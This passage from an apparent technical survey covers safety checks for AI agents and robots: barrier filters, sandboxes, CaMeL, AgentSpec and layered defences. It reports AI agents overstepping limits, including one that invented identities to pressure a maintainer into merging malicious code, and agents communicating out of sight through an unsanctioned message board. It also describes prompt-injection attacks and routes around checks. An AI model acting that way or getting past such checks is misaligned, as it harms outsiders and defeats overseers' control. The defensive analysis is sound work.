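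| Distance to the line | Highest permitted speed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

From three metres on, the remaining distance halves about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero. The robot may reverse at any speed. The filter works without any information about the robot's task.

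The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the robot moves at its commanded speed. If a sloping floor makes it roll 0.2 metres per second faster than its command, then at the filter's limit ḣ is −0.5h − 0.2, and the robot comes to rest 40 centimetres past the line. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that a system under disturbances stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. A designer who knows the maximum disturbance can move the line back to compensate.

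The filter also has to run often enough to stop the robot in time. If it ran only once every three seconds, it would allow a speed of one metre per second two metres from the line, and the robot would be a metre past the line by the next update.

The condition also requires that a safe command exists. In the example, the robot could choose any speed instantly, but a heavy robot takes time to brake. At three metres per second, braking at no more than one metre per second squared, it needs 4.5 metres to stop. Four metres from the line, it has not yet broken the constraint, but no command can prevent it from doing so. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for one class of systems under which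 the filter always has a solution. For the braking robot, the designer can subtract the stopping distance from h. At four metres and three metres per second, h is then 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which is already unsafe, so a filter using this h would have slowed the robot earlier.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a working filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A robot must still act when it is in an unsafe state. *FAITH* (2026), a method tested in part on a humanoid robot with 29 joints, estimates whether any safe future exists and tries to reduce the harm if none does.

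### Safe options under a learned planner

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) puts barrier functions inside the options of a hierarchical agent. In the main tests, 15 to 40 simulated cars share a road layout such as a roundabout or a tollgate. Each car has a planner that picks among five options: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lanes left, or change lanes right. An option runs until it achieves its aim or reaches a time limit.

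At every time step, the option solves a small optimisation problem to choose the steering and acceleration. The barrier conditions are hard constraints that cover the road's edges and every other vehicle within sensor range, and the required gap grows with the car's speed. The option's target, such as a higher speed, is a soft constraint that the optimisation can miss with a penalty, so if the two conflict, the car stays safe and misses the target.

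A neural network sets the numbers in this problem, including how quickly a car may approach the edge of its safe set and how large the safety zones are. Training adjusts the network, so it can change how cautious a barrier condition is, within fixed bounds, but it cannot remove the condition.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that if the constraints hold at the start and every command satisfies the barrier conditions, the constraints hold at all later times. This holds whichever options the planner picks. The guarantee is stronger than that of a constrained Markov decision process, which limits only an average over runs. But "the start" includes the moment when another vehicle first comes into range, so the theorem does not cover a car that is already too close when it appears. The optimisation must also always have a solution, and the model of the car must be accurate. It was not accurate in the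 experiments, because the barrier conditions used a simplified model of a car's motion while the simulator ran a full physics engine.

The cars did very well anyway. Between 97 and 99 per cent reached their destinations, compared with 11 to 85 per cent for the best of four existing methods on each layout. Ahmad and colleagues then changed one component at a time:

| Layout | Full method | Planner picks options at random | Road-edge limits dropped at random, half the time | Controller without barrier functions |
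|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 91% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 60% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 55% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 92% | 0% |

This is the best experimental support for checking the parts. Most cars still arrived when the planner chose blindly, but almost none did without barrier functions. The last column probably overstates the effect, because removing the barrier functions meant switching to another type of controller, which may have driven badly for other reasons. Dropping the road-edge limits is a cleaner test, and it lowered the arrival rate by 7 to 44 percentage points.

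The results also suggest that an agent with safe options still needs a good planner. Between 6 and 35 per cent of the random planner's cars failed, a figure that combines crashes with cars that got stuck. On roundabouts, its travel time, measured with a penalty for failures, was more than twice the trained planner's.

The claim that a designer can test a part once and reuse it holds up fairly well, but only in conditions similar to those of the test. With newly trained planners, options trained at the intersection brought 96 per cent of cars through the merging and roundabout layouts, compared with 99 per cent for options trained on those layouts. But when Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97 to 90 per cent.

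### Subgoals that no safe action can reach

A planner can give a safe option a subgoal that it can't reach safely. If the corridor robot's next subgoal is behind the person, and the corridor is too narrow to pass, the robot will creep up to the line and wait there, keeping the constraint but failing the task.

The robot can get stuck even when a safe route exists. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied controllers that combine a soft goal with a hard barrier condition, as the options in HMARL-CBF do. In their example, a point moves across a plane towards a goal, and a round obstacle lies directly above the goal. If the point starts at certain positions above the obstacle, it comes to rest on top of it. The goal pulls the point straight into the obstacle there, the barrier condition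 cancels the pull, and nothing pushes the point sideways. A small nudge doesn't help, because the controller corrects horizontal errors six times as strongly as vertical ones and brings the point back. Reis and colleagues fixed this by rotating the function that defines the pull whenever the point nears the obstacle, so that the pull never lines up with the barrier.

That repair works if the goal is reachable. If it isn't, a time limit on the option lets the planner choose something else, but a badly trained planner will keep choosing unreachable subgoals. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) traces this problem to a common training method that helps the low-level policy learn from failed attempts by treating the place where the agent stopped as if it had been the subgoal. The paper proposes giving the planner credit only when the low-level policy reaches the assigned subgoal. ITES, the system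 from Gorbov and colleagues, discourages unreachable subgoals with its penalty on expected cost.

In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), an agent that spends too long on a subgoal switches at run time to the best remaining one. It can start again from where it is because the low-level policy kept to the safety constraints during the failed attempt. This seems the right division of labour for robots, with the low-level policy keeping to the constraints and the planner handling failures, provided failures are reported to the planner.

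### Limits inside a tool

The same filters can be applied to a language model's commands. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier functions that override or adjust those commands before they reach a machine's motors. But an email has no speed or distance to limit, so the designer of an office tool has to write the limits directly.

Read-only access is the simplest check. A tool that looks up sales figures can use a database account that isn't allowed to change anything. This is more reliable than scanning each query for forbidden words, because there are many ways to change a database record and some of them look like reads. Read-only access protects the company's data from damage but not from leaks, since leaking data only requires reading it.

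To enforce a spending cap, a payment tool has to keep a running total across calls, somewhere the model cannot write to. It should also reserve the money before it pays, or it could approve two simultaneous payments against the same £100.

A file tool can prevent overwriting by having the operating system create a file only if no file of that name exists. It can also save every change as a new version, which makes most mistakes reversible.

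A tool that blocks an action still has to handle the request. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2025 paper on guardrails for generative AI, describes a complete safety filter as having a monitor that detects unsafe actions, a fallback policy that supplies safe ones, and a rule for switching between them. Guardrails for language models typically have only the monitor.

*Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) describes a network-defence system that replaces each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. That suits network settings, but the same approach in email might send a message to the wrong person. An email tool does better to save the original message as a draft and ask a human to approve it.

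Robot filters also have a proof that covers any controller, which office tools mostly lack. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tries to supply one. It builds a filter from logs of an agent's past actions and their outcomes, and bounds the probability of irreversible harm within a task of limited length. The bound holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for every controller that respects the filter. The tests used one filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, with that agent and three language models.

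### Sandboxes

A limit built into a tool applies only to that tool. Many agents can also run shell commands, and one command can delete a file that the file tool is blocked from overwriting. A sandbox solves this by enforcing the limit in the operating system.

The harness starts the command as a process with restricted rights. Whenever the process tries to open a file or a network connection, the kernel checks the request against the sandbox's rules and refuses anything they do not allow. Any program the process starts inherits the same restrictions, so they apply whether the agent uses a standard command, a downloaded program or a script it has just written.

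Sandboxes differ in strength. A container gives a process its own view of files and networks but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the process escape. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel on simulated hardware, which provides stronger isolation but uses more memory and usually takes longer to start.

For the office agent, a sandbox might let commands read the sales folder and write to a drafts folder, but block network access. Rules are harder to write for the market research subagent, which needs the network. A list of permitted addresses can include a search engine, but it cannot allow a query about market trends while blocking one that contains a customer's name.

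### Vetting skills before installation

Skills come from many authors, and a reviewer can examine each one before anyone installs it. The basic method is to compare the skill's stated purpose with what its files do. A skill that formats spreadsheets, for example, should not need to read stored passwords. Automated scanners can search the scripts for such operations, and a trial run in a sandbox with invented data shows which files and network addresses the skill uses. The reviewer then records a cryptographic hash of the approved files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them, and the harness loads only the version that matches.

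A trial run covers only the inputs the reviewer tried. The hash covers only the files in the bundle, so a skill that fetches some of its instructions from a website can change after approval. Two skills that pass separately may still be unsafe together.

A skill's instructions are harder to vet than its scripts. A sandbox can contain a script, but the instructions go into the planner's prompt, where they can influence calls to every tool the planner has. A skill whose scripts have no network access could still lead the planner to send an email. Vetting one skill therefore does little to show that the whole agent is safe unless the tools have their own limits.

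### A sandbox that held

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how much the choice of limits matters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents had open access to the internet. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse of their models in cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

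On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, though most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

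In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it is unclear to what extent the agent understood that its targets were real.

No agent tried to escape its sandbox. The opinion article *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this kind of incident an authority failure, because the agent went beyond its task using access it already had. In a containment failure, an agent defeats the controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

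The incident is evidence both for and against relying on limits in individual skills and tools. AISI's limit held in every run, including those in which the agent behaved worst. But it protected AISI's own systems, and no comparable limit protected outsiders. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not expect them to use that access against people, and had not instructed them not to. A narrower limit, such as allowing access only to a prepared collection of tools, would have prevented the contact with the maintainer.

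AISI drew a similar lesson and is now adding the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations to its cyber ranges, where staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, which suggests it does not expect to foresee every limit it will need.

### What limits in the parts cannot do

A skill or tool usually has no information about why the planner is calling it. The airline's new cancellation tool would stop the workaround, but it would also turn away a customer who upgraded in good faith and fell ill the next morning, because it cannot distinguish the two bookings. Similarly, the email tool cannot determine whether a message containing a customer's name is a leak or an ordinary invoice.

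Designers can partly address this by giving each purpose its own tool. Instead of one general email tool, the office agent could have a tool that sends each invoice only to the customer it concerns, and another that sends approved reports to the partner. Each tool can then have a strict limit that fits its purpose. This works well for routine tasks that designers can list in advance, but poorly for text that the planner writes freely, because a tool that receives a finished report cannot determine which sentences came from the customer spreadsheet.

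An agent's individual parts also tend to have short time horizons. Gorbov and colleagues tested a version of ITES that had no planner and checked its actions in imagined rollouts of up to ten steps. It had considerably higher safety costs than the full system because it could not account for later dangers. Longer rollouts made the world model's predictions unreliable.

Tight limits can make an agent less useful, so people sometimes loosen them. In the AISI case, the agents needed software from the internet, and a test without internet access would have been less informative about what a human attacker could do with the same models. For robots, limits can have little effect on performance. A barrier filter does not change safe commands, and the cars in HMARL-CBF were faster than those of the competing methods on most layouts, after adjusting for failures. A planner can also learn to work within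 its limits. FAITH trains the task policy with the filter in place. In theory, with a perfect filter and perfect training, this yields the best policy that satisfies the constraint wherever satisfying it is possible. Office tools rarely have such a precise definition of the smallest necessary change, so their limits will probably block more harmless work.

Finally, an agent may depend on parts that nobody has vetted. A sandbox works well for code that runs on the company's own machines, because the kernel enforces the rules without relying on the code to follow them. But the company can't sandbox a remote service or another company's agent, so it can check those only at the boundary.

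## The case for checking every call between planner and tool

A language model can act only through tool calls, so a check that runs before every call applies to every action the model tries to take, including calls to remote services that nobody can sandbox. The same check works for any planner and for any skill that influences the planner, including unvetted skills.

The call is also the first point where the action is specific. The office agent's plan contains a step for emailing the partner, but the call contains the address and the full text of the report. Some facts that determine whether an action is safe do not exist before the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, tried to express 28 security policies so that software could verify them from an agent's program before it ran. They succeeded with 22, but the other six depended on conditions at the time of the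 call, such as who had access to a shared file.

The check can also be ordinary software. A sentence hidden in a spreadsheet might lead a language model to treat the partner as entitled to customer records, but it has no effect on code that compares an address with a list. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that stops 99 per cent of attacks is a security failure, because an attacker only has to find one of the remaining 1 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

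### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's work on the problem. The panel worried most that a malicious user would write a program to take control of the operating system and read other people's secrets. It had little faith in testing as a defence, because every known team that had tried to break into such a computer had succeeded, and a failed attempt would not have shown that the computer was secure.

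The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may access a piece of data. Every access has to go through it, no program can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. In an agent, the language model takes the place of the user's program. It does useful work but may be following a stranger's instructions, so the monitor should be outside the model. By this standard, a second language model makes a poor monitor, because text can influence it and nobody can analyse it completely.

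Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the first condition into a general design principle, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. Levchenko (2017) reprints the relevant page in *Principles* for a university course. Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences from the principle that matter for agents.

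Designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier approval. If an employee tells the office agent to "always allow" emails to the partner before the agent has opened the customer spreadsheet, that approval would also cover an email sent afterward that the employee might never have approved.

The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is much harder for agents than it was for the Air Force. The employee's instructions and the text of a web page end up in the same prompt, and the model may base its next call on either. The harness receives the same kind of call in both cases.

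Two more of their principles apply to the rules themselves. The rules should refuse any access they don't explicitly permit. A user will soon complain if someone forgets to permit a harmless action, but normal use may never reveal a failure to forbid a harmful one. The mechanism should also be simple, because people have to inspect it to find the improper routes that ordinary use doesn't exercise.

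### How CaMeL checks a call

Anderson's panel also concluded that designers could rarely make a system secure by adding security afterwards. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, instead redesigns the agent around the check. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read.

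CaMeL starts with a planner that receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. For the office agent's sales report, with a simple search tool in place of the research subagent, the program might look like this:

```
sales  = read_file("joint_sales")
market = search_web("market trends")
report = ask_quarantined_model("Write a report", sales, market)
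send_email(to=partner_address, body=report)
```

A second language model, the quarantined model, processes all the untrusted text. It receives text and returns a value, but it can't call tools and never communicates with the planner.

An interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the actual tool calls. It attaches tags to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. (The paper calls these tags capabilities, which gives the system its name.) Any value that depends on other values inherits their restrictions. In the example, the tags develop as follows:

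| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's address | The employee's request | Anyone |
| Sales data | Company file | Employees |
| Market information | Public web pages, untrusted | Anyone |
| Report | Company file and web pages | Employees |

Before each call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags, and decides whether to allow it. The email policy might require that the address come from a trusted source and that every recipient be allowed to read the text. The partner's address meets the first requirement because the employee supplied it. The email fails the second because only employees may read the report, so the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee for approval. The check catches the accidental leak without relying on a model to notice that the report contains customer names.

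Suppose one of the web pages contains an instruction to send the sales file to a stranger. The planner never receives the page, so the instruction can't add a call to the program. The quarantined model receives the page and may try to follow the instruction, but the most it can do is return a bad report.

In 2023 Willison proposed keeping the two models apart, but separation alone leaves a gap. A user might ask an agent to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts that address, so someone who has altered the notes could make it return a different one. The planner's program would run exactly as written and send the document to the wrong person.

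CaMeL closes the gap by tagging the address as untrusted because it came from the notes, so the email policy can refuse it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, work through a similar case in a formal language and confirm that an address from an untrusted email stays untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further with machine-checked proofs. In its example, two separated models can leak private notes in a reply, but with tags and a policy the interpreter never sends such a reply, however the quarantined model behaves.

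This also partly solves a problem with limits inside tools. Unlike an email tool by itself, the interpreter can determine whether any of a report came from the customer spreadsheet, but not which part. A report with only regional totals would carry the same tags as one with every customer's name, so CaMeL would block both. The company could have a person approve each report, or give the agent a tool that returns only totals and marks them as readable by the partner.

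### CaMeL's results and their cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attacks hidden in the data. In the June 2025 version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent.

Later tests by other groups found fewer completed tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on the same 97 tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the planner's program did not do what the user wanted, and 26 failed because the policies blocked the program. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for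 SecureClaw. The figure of 29 comes from a version of CaMeL adapted to a competitor's test setup, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. In the evaluation for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also much slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, provide the best evidence on why agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. They tested five models in multi-agent systems that ran CaMeL with no policies. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

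There were no policies to block calls, so most of this loss must come from the fixed program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures happened because the planner had to commit to its steps before any data came in. Like Soteria's plans, the program covers only what the planner anticipated. The planner must also know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions.

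The security benefit in this study had the same source. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent, again with no policies. The remaining successful attacks all passed through handoffs between agents. The interpreter stood between the models and the tools in every run, but it enforced no rules about where data could go. The AgentDojo results are therefore stronger evidence for keeping the planner away from untrusted text than for checking the arguments of each call. The evidence for checking arguments comes mostly from the altered-address case and the formal proofs.

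The average also hides large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. Better models may make prompt injection less common, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune. They cite a large public competition in which attackers adapted to their targets and had some success against every frontier model.

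### Writing rules with AgentSpec

A call check can also work with an ordinary agent that decides one step at a time. This avoids the cost of a fixed program, but the planner then reads untrusted text, and the rules have to catch whatever it does as a result. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response:

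```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This rule applies when the agent is about to transfer money. The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to approve the transfer if the recipient isn't a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, have it reconsider, or run a different action that the designer chose in advance. A condition is a function that someone writes in ordinary code, and it can use the history of the run as well as the current call. For the office agent, a rule could run on each email and test whether the recipient is outside the company and the text contains any name from the customer list.

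Wang and colleagues first tested the language on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. Their rules flagged 333 of these programs. About two-thirds of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent had not produced the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

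Researchers wrote rules against ten kinds of hazard for a simulated household robot. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to wet, which include a houseplant but not a laptop. The rules cut the share of dangerous tasks the robot completed from as much as 79 per cent in a category to zero, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation. The checks added only milliseconds.

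These are good results, but they mostly show that the language can express the necessary rules. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the code agent from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. A company that deploys an agent has no such list, so its rules will probably catch a smaller share of the problems.

AgentSpec also departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's default by letting the agent proceed when no rule applies to a call. A designer can still list permitted items inside a rule, as in the pouring example, but AgentSpec does not block a hazardous action that no rule covers.

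### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the rules that a designer would otherwise forget. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for accidents caused by interactions between components that each work correctly.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change events and send emails. When a user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain the change. The email mentions the nature of the appointment, although no tool has malfunctioned and no attacker is involved.

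The analysis starts with the people the agent affects, including those who never use it. For each of them, the designer writes down what they value and a possible loss that follows from it. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. Other attendees value timely notice, so another is a late update. The designer then works out which agent behaviours could cause each loss and decides which losses are serious enough to prevent.

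Each serious loss leads to a requirement, which must then become a rule that software can enforce. "Do not reveal private information" is too vague to enforce, so Doshi and colleagues replace it with an information-flow rule: event details are hidden from people who are not attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and an email may not contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. The requirement to notify attendees becomes a rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

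A policy engine outside the agent would intercept every call and apply these rules. It would block forbidden flows, require certain calls, let safe ones through, and ask the user about uncertain ones. The user might have to confirm an email to an outside address but not one to a colleague. Requiring a call is harder than blocking one. To enforce a required email, the engine has to keep a record of the earlier change and refuse other calls until the agent has sent the email.

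The rules depend on labels attached to the data. Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply these labels through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool would have to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. If a label is "unsure", the engine can ask the user.

The evidence for this proposal so far comes from a formal model. Doshi and colleagues described the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. Doshi and colleagues assumed that the labels were correct. They have yet to build the policy engine, so nobody knows how many ordinary tasks it would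 block.

For the office agent, the same analysis would begin with the customers, who never use the agent but could lose their privacy. It would probably lead to a rule against sending data from customer files to outside addresses or including it in web searches.

### Who writes the rules

The most practical objection to checking every call is that someone has to write and maintain the rules. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation. Willison is otherwise enthusiastic about CaMeL, but he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, expect that organisations with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

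Asking the user whenever the rules are unclear shifts the checking to the user, and people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk, so that reading a calendar needs little checking, moving a file needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and an external email or payment needs full checks. This should reduce the number of requests, but in the office example the risky action is the purpose of the task, so the employee would still have to read the report.

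Language models can draft rules. In the AgentSpec study, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 87 per cent of risky programs in a test set. Its rules for the household robot correctly flagged 71 per cent of the hazards, and 96 per cent of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better. The remaining gaps are less dangerous in a system that permits only listed actions, because a forgotten rule blocks a task and the user complains.

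Doshi and colleagues argue that designers can't state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent, and recommend securing agents that do one job. This seems right for now. A company can list what a calendar agent should be able to do, and writing the rules is worth the effort because the agent performs the same task many times. An assistant that does anything its user asks would need either very broad permissions or constant approval.

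### Harm inside a permitted call

A call can satisfy every rule and still do harm. Suppose a web page gives the office agent false market figures. The agent puts them in a report that contains no customer data and sends it to the correct partner. CaMeL's tags record that the report depends on an untrusted page, but the same is true of every report that uses web research. A policy that blocked all such reports would make the agent useless for this task.

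The agent's final answer can also cause harm without another tool call. Tallam and Miller describe a document that contains a hidden instruction to forward a file. If the agent repeats the instruction in its summary, a person may carry it out. CaMeL checks the inputs to tools but does not inspect the text that the user receives. It also trusts the user's request completely, so if an employee pastes a malicious email into the request, that text reaches the planner.

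Designers can add a guard model to judge the content, though it will make errors of its own. They can also require approval only for calls where false information would do serious harm, such as payments. Neither remedy provides the kind of guarantee that made checking every call attractive.

Some calls are fully specified but don't show what they will do. An email call names its recipient, but a click at a screen position might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It leaves out policies about data because they need tools with a clear meaning.

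Their planner instead writes one long program with a branch for each situation it expects. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models without the defence. Hidden instructions could not add new actions, but Foerster and colleagues showed that false information on the screen could still steer the agent into a harmful branch. In one test, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to another website. The click was permitted because the program already contained a step for closing cookie notices.

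Designers can avoid much of this problem by giving agents specific tools instead of a mouse. The objection is harder to answer for robots and for options that run over many steps. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a single check can't cover an agent's intentions, surroundings and movements, because the relevant information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. A check can compare the planned visits with the caregiver's instructions before the robot moves. Only up-to-date information about the building can show that a clinical procedure has closed one of the rooms, and only the control loop can keep the robot's movements safe. If the planner makes a single call to visit a room, a check on that call comes too early to catch a later closure or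 an unsafe movement on the way.

### Routes around the check

The guarantee also depends on the checking software, and CaMeL's interpreter falls short of Anderson's third condition. The interpreter has to track data through every construct of its programming language, and Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw in this tracking that Garby, Gordon and Sands found. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential file mentions a certain customer. If the file doesn't mention the customer, the value can stay tagged as harmless even though the "no" now reveals that fact. A stricter interpreter could correct this implementation fault.

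Even a correct refusal can reveal information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that an attacker who can read blocked requests, including their arguments, may learn the private data in them. In the paper's example, showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless. A company should therefore protect its log of blocked emails as carefully as its customer file. Tallam and Miller add that the number of calls, their timing and any error messages can also depend on private data.

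More basically, a check covers only the channels that pass through it. If the office agent can run scripts, the harness can check the command that starts a script, but not the network connections the script then opens. Designers may not know about every channel. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

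The best reply is to run scripts in a sandbox that blocks every network connection except those the approved tools use, so that a script can send data out only through a tool and its check. This restores complete mediation on the company's own machines, provided the designers have also accounted for every shared service the sandbox leaves open.

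## The case for checking at every level

A system whose call check needs a sandbox behind it already has two layers, and many security researchers would add more. Checks at each level miss different leaks, but a leak often has to pass through several levels, and a check that catches it at any one of them is enough to stop it.

Security engineers call checking at every level defence in depth. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no single layer is enough, and recommends independent controls that cover each other's failures. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that layers can't replace one another. A guardrail at the moment of action can't fully undo the effect of poisoned information the agent has already read, and an agent with clean information can still make a bad plan.

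### What a second check is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on its miss rate, which is the share of unsafe actions it lets through, and on whether it misses the same actions as the other checks. Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of unsafe actions, and either can block an action. If their failures are independent, both miss 4 per cent of unsafe actions (0.2 × 0.2). A third such check lowers this to 0.8 per cent, which is better than a single check that misses 1 per cent. But if the checks all fail on the same actions, the joint miss rate stays at 20 per cent however many there are.

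Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

where φ is the correlation between their failures. With miss rates of 20 per cent and φ = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. That is three times the figure for independent checks.

Adding checks can also block more safe actions, because an action must pass every check. If four independent checks each block 5 per cent of safe actions, together they block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If they all raise false alarms on the same actions, the total stays at 5 per cent. Making checks more independent therefore helps them stop more harm but also increases false alarms.

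### Why checks fail together

Two guard models that run on the same language model will probably share many of its mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that forecasting errors by copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using a different kind of model for one of the guards may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that their errors were still correlated.

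Checks can also rely on the same incomplete information. If a plan reviewer and a call check both work from a subagent's summary, both will miss whatever the summary leaves out, even if different companies built them.

An omitted rule has the same effect. Soteria's plan verifier and its call check enforce the same formulas, which don't forbid upgrading a booking in order to cancel it. An agent that did this while following the formulas would pass both checks.

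*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested how much this matters for call checks, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a check should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were guard models from two companies.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
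|---|---|---|---|
| Two guard models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a guard model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

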